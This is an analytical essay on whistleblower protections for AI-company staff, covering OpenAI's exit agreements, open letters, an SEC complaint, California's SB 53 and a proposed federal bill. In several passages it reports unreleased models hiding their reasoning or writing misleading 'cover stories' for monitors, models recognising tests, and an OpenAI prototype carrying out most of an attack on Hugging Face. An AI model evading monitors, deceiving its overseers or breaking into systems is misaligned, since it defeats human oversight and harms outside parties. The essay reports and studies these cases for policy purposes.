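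OpenAI may well be right that it never took anyone's equity, but the threat of doing so could still keep employees silent. Those who signed and said nothing gave the company no reason to carry it out.

The release also had gaps. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it covered a majority of past employees. OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. The secrecy term caused a problem even for those who were released, because saying "OpenAI released me" would reveal that there had been an agreement. One former employee noticed this and asked the company for permission before mentioning the release in public. OpenAI agreed, but a more cautious person might not have asked.

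The largest gap in the May 2024 changes was that they left in place the duty of confidentiality OpenAI staff accept when they join. Even Kokotajlo, who took on no new obligations when he left, was still bound by what he had signed when he joined.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that, without effective government oversight, AI company employees are among the few people who can hold those companies accountable to the public. They asked the companies to make four commitments, which VentureBeat printed in full:

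1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Current and former staff must have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. Staff may also raise their concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company may not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

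The fourth commitment was the most demanding for companies because it would sometimes protect staff who leaked information. The signatories accepted that staff should not reveal secrets unnecessarily, and that they should first try a company's anonymous process if it had an adequate one. Until a company had such a process, the signatories wanted its staff to remain free to go to the public.

If a company had adopted all four commitments, the evaluator with ten runs who objected to the words "ruled out" in a system card could first take her logs anonymously to the board, a regulator or the independent organisation. If they all ignored her, she could publish the number of runs. With only the first three commitments, she could still say publicly that the claim was too strong, but she might have to leave out the number of runs, which proved her point.

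Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The five who gave their names (Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler) had all left. The four who still worked there signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, according to Kokotajlo. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while employed at one of these companies. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

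OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. DeepMind did not immediately respond.

OpenAI had by then conceded most of the first commitment. The hotline met part of the second, but the signatories also wanted a route to regulators and independent experts, and a guarantee of anonymity that they could verify. The company's statement did not address the fourth commitment. This omission is understandable, since the company would have had to let individual employees decide when its procedures had failed. But a narrower promise, such as protecting disclosures about test results that contradict a published claim, would have been much less risky.

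### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI whistleblowers also filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor protection laws, alleging that the old agreements had been illegal. A letter dated 1 July 2024 to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, urged the agency to act. Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared a copy with the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

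SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to enforce one, breaks the rule. OpenAI's assurance that it had never cancelled anyone's equity would therefore not be a complete defence if threatening to do so discouraged people from going to the SEC.

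The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News. Read literally, a lifelong ban on criticism would cover a report to a regulator. The whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI made employees waive their right to whistleblower compensation, NDTV reported. The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties that result from their information, so a waiver removes one reason to risk reporting.

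OpenAI had already abandoned the non-disparagement clause when the letter was written. The whistleblowers asked the commissioners to approve an investigation into the earlier agreements and to review the company's efforts to correct them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records twice in July, and he then gave the company until 15 August to say whether it had removed the restrictive language and to supply the updated agreements.

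The SEC rule protects only reports about securities violations, so an AI evaluator would have to argue that the company had misled its investors. A claim that testing had "ruled out" a dangerous capability might qualify if investors relied on it and staff knew it was unsupported, but a sincere judgement that ten runs were enough probably would not. The rule may matter more now that Anthropic has listed its shares on Nasdaq, because the public can buy them and a misleading statement about safety could affect many more investors.

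### A letter that the companies endorsed

Two years after "Right to Warn", a much larger group of employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that was much easier for their employers to accept. Released on 28 July 2026, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

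The signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and some were senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). akrolsmir copied the public list on the day of publication and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). About three-quarters had given their names, whereas all the current OpenAI employees who signed "Right to Warn" did so anonymously.

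Some staff may have become much less afraid, but signing the 2026 letter was a poor test of whether someone could safely criticise a release. The signatories were asking something of governments and did not accuse their employers of misconduct. Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which makes it more surprising that 267 people still withheld their names.

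The letter shows how widely staff shared a concern about the speed of automated AI research. It does not identify a faulty evaluation or a model that a company should have held back, and the signatories' request did not depend on either.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself.

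Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpassed people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report relaying The Wall Street Journal. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race might later lead a company to "skip steps in the oversight process".

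Coxon was therefore predicting how companies would behave under competition, not reporting a bad evaluation or a broken rule. His authority came from having worked inside two of those companies. His one observation about testing was that models recognising when they are being tested had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first equity there would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which helps answer the common suspicion that AI companies' warnings about enormously powerful AI are advertising. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI because he owned equity in it, although calling the company irresponsible was unlikely to raise its value. Under the agreements OpenAI used until May 2024, he could have lost that equity for such criticism.

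Anthropic did not immediately comment on his departure. But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed with him the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

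Hubinger's reply is in some ways stronger evidence than the resignation. He was still employed, used his own name, and was describing the state of work he led. The 10% estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check. The admission that there was no plan is more useful, because Anthropic could have contradicted it by producing one. The exchange suggests that staff at Anthropic could say alarming things in public without losing their jobs, at least when the company's chief executive was issuing similar warnings.

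### Unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said these models had become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

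This is closer to a dispute about evaluations than anything in the two open letters, because the sources described what happened in tests. But Mills doesn't name the models or the tests, or report how often the behaviour occurred, which matters because a model that hides its reasoning once in 10,000 runs presents a different problem from one that does so in half of them. It is also unclear how many of the sources had seen the results themselves, since some of those who described the debates worked outside the two companies.

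The sources also disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted companies to stop training new models, and another group favoured keeping the most capable models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson said of the last idea that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face attack supports this claim, because a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

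Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In Mills's account, neither company denied that its staff held these fears. Employees had also told her they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that the article gave no executive's response to that charge.

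Politicians reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved "to hear directly from these employees", but the employees had spoken on condition of anonymity, which would make that difficult. Senator Brian Schatz, who had questioned OpenAI about GPT-4o in 2024, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year.

### Too little detail to check

Critics have objected since 2024 that very little in these warnings can be verified. Platformer wrote in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" from the "Right to Warn" group would be disappointed, and complained that people who sign such letters fail to connect their fears to particular products and decisions. It also acknowledged that the signatories would likely reply that their agreements forbade them to say more.

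| Warning | Who spoke | Most specific claim | Evaluation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 7 named, 6 anonymous | Confidentiality agreements block staff from voicing concerns | None |
| Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Named | Microsoft tested a new Bing without a safety board's approval | None, but a specific pre-release review |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Mostly named | None about a particular company | None |
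| Coxon, September 2026 | Named | Models routinely recognise tests | None |
| Axios report, November 2026 | Anonymous | Unreleased models hid their reasoning from monitors | Internal tests, not named |

Kokotajlo was free of the non-disparagement clause but still bound by confidentiality when he made one detailed allegation about a release. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. Kokotajlo told the Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He said he had been told that the board had not approved the test, and that it did nothing to stop a wider launch after it found out.

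Microsoft disputed this at the time. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told the Times that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Because Kokotajlo had named a product, a country, a year and a committee, Microsoft could give a factual answer, and the companies' records could show who was right. But he was passing on what colleagues had told him, and his duty of confidentiality kept him from publishing those records to prove the allegation.

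In August 2024 he gave another checkable figure, telling Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of roughly 30 staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI remained. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks. OpenAI repeated its June statement about its "track record" and "rigorous debate". It did not give a different number, though no confidentiality agreement would have stopped it from correcting his figures if it thought they were wrong.

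The reply also fits the cases described earlier. The people who revealed GPT-4o's single week of testing, and the emails about inadequate monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, spoke anonymously to newspapers. They gave dates, decisions and managers' stated reasons, while most of those who spoke under their own names kept to opinions. One would expect this if staff feared the consequences of revealing details. They had some reason to, since OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking.

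Confidentiality explains less about the Axios report, because its sources were already anonymous and could have described a particular test without being named. They may have worried that any detail would identify them because so few people had seen the results, which is plausible for an unreleased model. But a reader can't tell whether a source withheld details for that reason or had only heard about the tests from colleagues. Having two dozen sources makes it very likely that the fear is real and widespread, but it is much weaker evidence of how the models behaved, because the sources may all be repeating the same few results.

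Secrecy has little bearing on Coxon's warning. He said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners, so there was no hidden document that would have proved him right. His warning is a forecast and has to be judged on arguments and public evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model often recognised tests and that its reasoning had become harder to monitor, which supports Coxon's remark about testing and part of what Mills's sources described.

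A confidentiality duty therefore hides less when the company has already published more. An employee who objected to the Astra release could have cited its system card, but one who objected to GPT-4o's week of testing had no published document to cite.

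## California's SB 53 and the reporting channels it requires

The people who described GPT-4o's week of testing to a newspaper spoke anonymously, and California's whistleblower law would probably not have protected them if OpenAI had identified them. A second law for people in their position, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It protects certain AI company employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but only if they report it to someone on a short list. The act also forbids companies to mislead people about catastrophic risk, so a false statement about that risk in a system card can be a violation that staff may report.

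*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. An official checking a system card might learn most from someone who ran the tests. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

### Whom the act covers

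The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies subject to Californian and European rules.

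SB 53's bans on retaliation and on misleading statements about catastrophic risk apply to every frontier developer. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and run an anonymous reporting channel. The act's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that misled the public would break the law but could not be fined under it.

A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that causes injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

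An employee who tests models for cyberattack or bioweapon abilities almost certainly qualifies, but contractors and outside testers don't because they are not employees. The definition depends on what an employee is responsible for, not what she knows, so a software engineer who sees a colleague delete inconvenient results may not qualify. David Robinson, who oversaw the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, might have had to argue that this work counted as managing risk.

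Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, writes that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also criticizes the law but credits the legislature with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

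SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees outside this definition to report violations of the act under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower statute. Work Lawyers, a California employment law site, describes section 1102.5 as covering reports about virtually any law by almost any worker in the state. The engineer who saw the deleted results could therefore report a misleading system card to the attorney general under that section.

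An employee outside SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee loses more protection if the company has broken no law. Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* explains that the older statute protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a violation of a statute, or noncompliance with a rule or regulation. SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a danger that is legal.

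### What she must believe

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" her information shows that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She can meet this standard even if she turns out to be wrong.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

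- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

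These limits exclude many things that worry safety staff. If a chatbot's advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unrelated households, the deaths would not count as a single incident. An employee who wanted OpenAI to study emotional reliance on GPT-4o before releasing it would have had a serious concern that fell outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The danger test does little to help the evaluator from the earlier example, because her ten failed runs are not evidence that the model is dangerous. She would do better to report a violation of the act, and the company's system card might contain one.

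### When a system card breaks the law

Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which any outside evaluators were involved. It can put these in a system card. The act doesn't set a minimum number of test runs or a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its safety framework. Neither ban is limited to system cards, so both could apply to a blog post or to the summaries of internal risk that large developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services.

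The exception covers a statement only if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believes that ten failed runs rule out a capability has acted in good faith, but a court could still find the claim unreasonable.

The evaluator's company has now published its card with the words "ruled out". She can point out that ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%. The company might answer with other evidence, such as failures on much easier tasks, which could make the claim reasonable even though her ten runs could not support it alone. Her case is much stronger if the company had no other evidence.

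Her earlier objections also matter, because if she told her managers in writing that the phrase was wrong and they published it without further evidence, they would find it harder to claim good faith. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to object before publication, even when they expect to be overruled.

The error must also be material, a term the act does not define. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after the act took effect and reported a survey result of 0 out of 16 for the model, but that count included someone who had never directly answered. A correction would have slightly weakened the evidence without changing the conclusion, so a court might well consider the error immaterial.

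A company can reduce its legal risk by claiming only that it observed no success. The evaluator would then need to show that the company had broken its own framework, for instance by skipping a test it had promised to run. That would be difficult at OpenAI, whose framework lets the Safety Advisory Group use "holistic judgment".

The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes any material modification and a justification within 30 days. Staff may therefore know about a change up to 30 days before the public does.

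### Five people the evaluator could tell

If the evaluator is a covered employee at a large developer in California and has reasonable cause to think the published "ruled out" claim is materially misleading, her protection depends on whom she tells.

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected |
| The anonymous internal channel | Company must provide it; protected if the report reaches a listed person | Protected if the report reaches a listed person |
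| The attorney general | Protected | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected, unless it is a federal authority | Not protected, unless it is a government agency |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected |

Her manager is a "person with authority over the covered employee", one of the recipients SB 53 lists. The older statute uses almost the same words (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*). She should explain that she thinks the sentence misleads people about catastrophic risk, because neither law clearly protects her if she says only that she would have liked more time.

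An employee may use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information shows a violation or a catastrophic danger. This standard is easier to meet than the "reasonable cause" she needs for protection against retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly founded suspicion may therefore use the channel, but could be vulnerable to retaliation if her employer identifies her.

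SB 53's list of protected recipients includes people with authority over the employee and other *covered employees* with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not the reporting channel the law requires. A company lawyer who handles complaints but has no responsibility for safety incidents might fit neither category. The older statute fills most of this gap by protecting reports to any employee with authority to investigate or correct a violation. A court would probably be reluctant to let a company punish someone for using a channel the law made it provide, but SB 53 could have been drafted more clearly.

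If she goes to the attorney general, both laws protect her, and she does not have to report to the company first. She may also use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. SB 53 exempts her report from California's public records law. The attorney general may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider trade secrets and security risks. The act sets no deadline for a reply, and the attorney general, unlike the company, has no duty to tell her what happened.

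SB 53's list of who can receive protected whistleblower reports does not include the Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their incident reports there. An employee could still report a violation to that office under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects disclosures to government agencies in general.

An outside evaluator, such as a METR researcher, is neither a public authority nor someone with power over her, so neither law forbids the company to punish her for answering the evaluator's questions, even if the company authorised her to answer them. She would have more protection if she gave the same information to a US government testing body, which would presumably count as a "federal authority". The British institute that tested Astra would not count as one.

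Neither list includes journalists. If the employee sends the test logs to a newspaper, the company can treat this as a breach of confidentiality, even if every figure is correct and the system card broke the law. She could complain to the attorney general first and give an interview later, but the law would protect only the complaint. If she used only published information in the interview, she would at least avoid revealing a secret.

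SB 53 also bans rules and contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. A company can't use a confidentiality clause to keep the ten runs from the attorney general, but it can still use one to keep them from the press. A lifelong ban on criticism like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements would be hard to enforce against a report to the state. It is less clear whether the act protects someone who first reports a concern after leaving, because it refers only to an "employee".

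### If the company dismisses her

A dismissed employee who sues for retaliation must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that her protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The report need not have been the main reason.

The company must then meet a much higher standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. If a judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her over an unrelated missed deadline, the company should lose. This helps evaluators because employers can usually find some fault with an employee, and managers rarely write down that they are punishing a complaint.

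If she sent the logs to a journalist, the company would have a much better defence, because it could say that it dismissed her for the leak and would have done so even if she had not gone to the attorney general. These rules would also apply to a claim over dismissals such as those of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026, if the researchers were covered employees and had made protected reports.

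A whistleblower can ask a court for a temporary order before her case is decided. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The order stays in force during an appeal, but doesn't prevent the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable legal fees.

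SB 53 adds these remedies to those in other laws. It doesn't set a sum for lost pay or equity, or offer a reward like the SEC's. Under section 1102.5, an employer can face a civil fine of up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, according to Shouse Law Group. That is far less than the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose, so compensation and the temporary order are likely to matter far more to an AI researcher than the fine.

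### The anonymous channel

A large developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. The developer therefore needs a way to reply to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a message box run by an outside service.

The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, but the act doesn't expressly forbid it from doing so.

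Quarterly reporting should make it harder for managers to keep a complaint from directors, and directors who have received a report cannot later say they weren't told. But quarterly reports are slow compared with the pace of releases. If an evaluator objects just before a launch, the directors might not hear of it until long after customers have started using the model. The act doesn't require a company to delay a release while it investigates a complaint.

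Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only two people ran the ten attempts, any manager who reads a report mentioning those attempts will know who wrote it. The employee can leave out the detail, but then the investigator may not know which test to examine.

Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a permanent notice at work or in writing once a year. Companies do not have to publish their reporting procedure, the number of reports they receive or how they respond, so outsiders learn these things only if a company chooses to reveal them.

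### What the companies have published

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) campaigned in 2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. One unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. AIWI's *AI Companies*, which accompanied the campaign, showed that only OpenAI had made its policy and system public. None of the companies in the comparison published outcomes, such as how many reports they had received.

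The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, assessed the quality of the policies twice that year, in July and November. The table combines AIWI's finding with grades from both editions of the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last two columns come from the November edition, and the top mark is 10.

| Company | Policy public | July grade | November grade | Range of people protected | Ease of access |
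|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No | 1.54 | 4.9 | 10 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 3.56 | 4.8 | 3 | 10 |
| Anthropic | No | 2.44 | 4.7 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | No | 2.44 | 2.2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | No | 2.32 | 1.0 | 2 | 0 |

In July, the institute gave ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, a score of 8.35. Even the best companies scored well below that in November.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic may not have improved as much as their grades did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic had no public policy in November but had described its policy in a survey for the institute, including whom it covered and how it protected confidentiality. Anthropic's mark for the range of people protected rose from 2 to 10 in four months. Some of that rise probably reflects what Anthropic told the graders rather than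 any change for its staff.

OpenAI, by contrast, publicly released its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the outcry over its exit agreements. But the institute gave it only 3 for the range of people it protected. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the policy as general and lacking specific guarantees. It also pointed out that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company against the same complaints. An evaluator might reasonably hesitate to send that team her test logs.

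Anthropic's public information named three main channels for safety concerns. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a whistleblowing policy but had not made it public, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta's position is less clear because the institute and AIWI applied different tests. The institute gave Meta 8 for ease of access, while AIWI did not count its policy and system as public.

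All these grades predate SB 53's channel requirement. Anthropic updated its procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in March 2026, and OpenAI has since revised its own whistleblower policy. The Information describes OpenAI's change as a response to the concern that AI start-ups were ignoring rules that apply to every company, and expects it to put pressure on competitors. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets.

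In another safety index, published in July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI a failing grade, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those grades cover safety as a whole, so they cannot be used to tell whether the reporting channels improved after the law took effect.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

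The first public accusation under SB 53 came from the Midas Project, an outside watchdog group. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and treated it as its first model at the High threshold for cybersecurity. Within days, the group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

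OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's system card.

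The two sides disagreed about what the framework required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. This is a fair objection, because a safety framework does little to restrain a company that can decide what it means when releasing a model. But OpenAI disclosed its interpretation in the system card, which makes it harder to argue that it concealed what it had done.

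They also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI said that proxy evaluations and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had shown no long-range autonomy, though it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one fell short. OpenAI again relied on a rule-out, and this time its decision to omit a set of safeguards depended on it.

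An employee could have helped settle both questions. She might have known whether staff read the framework OpenAI's way before anyone tested the model, or adopted that interpretation when the safeguards weren't ready. She might also have known whether anyone on the advisory group doubted the proxy tests. She could have taken that information to the attorney general under either law. The Midas Project had only the public documents, and Nolan's account mentions no inside source.

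SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it, not the Midas Project or an employee, although an employee could sue over retaliation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling or penalty has followed.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a violation would be embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not violate the plan or lie about it.

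### Enforcement after the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The act treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only when it causes death or bodily injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November for unfair competition and public nuisance.

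In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require companies to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also proposed stronger protections against models bypassing a company's internal security.

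An amendment requiring monitoring would have helped the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the attack. Under the present act, they would have been protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had breached its framework or created a specific catastrophic danger. Under the amended act, they could have reported the absence of monitoring as a violation, and both California statutes would have protected them.

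Someone in government must also be able to assess technical complaints. Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office is "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

No covered employee's report under SB 53 has become public, which is unsurprising because the act keeps such reports confidential. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about the reports the office has reviewed, which may show whether staff are using the law at all. However, the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and bills in Congress would displace state laws like it.

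## The proposed US federal act and the law in the EU and the UK

SB 53 is a California law, so an evaluator employed in Seattle or Austin probably can't rely on it. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers in every state, but Congress has not passed it. The European Union has gone further in one respect, because workers there have been able to report inadequate testing of a powerful model as a breach of law in its own right since August 2026.

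### What the federal bill would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the US Congress, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no revenue or computing threshold, and it would apply to nearly any employer because it defines AI to include any system that learns from data, except common products with AI built in, such as word processors. Workers don't need a safety role to qualify, so a software engineer who sees a colleague delete inconvenient results would be covered. An outside tester whom OpenAI paid directly would be covered as a contractor. But the bill probably wouldn't protect a METR researcher from retaliation by OpenAI, because it restrains only her own employer.

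Workers could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a failure to deal properly with a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public health, public safety or national security.

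The first category suits an employee who finds that outsiders could copy a model's weights. It doesn't obviously cover agents that break into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, unless the security lapse also exposed the model to theft. An employee who foresaw that attack would do better to report it as a danger, or as a likely breach of the federal law against computer intrusion.

The danger provision covers conduct that is still legal, which the National Whistleblower Center considers particularly significant. It also sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require them to result from the same incident, so it could cover the 60 deaths in unrelated households that SB 53 leaves out.

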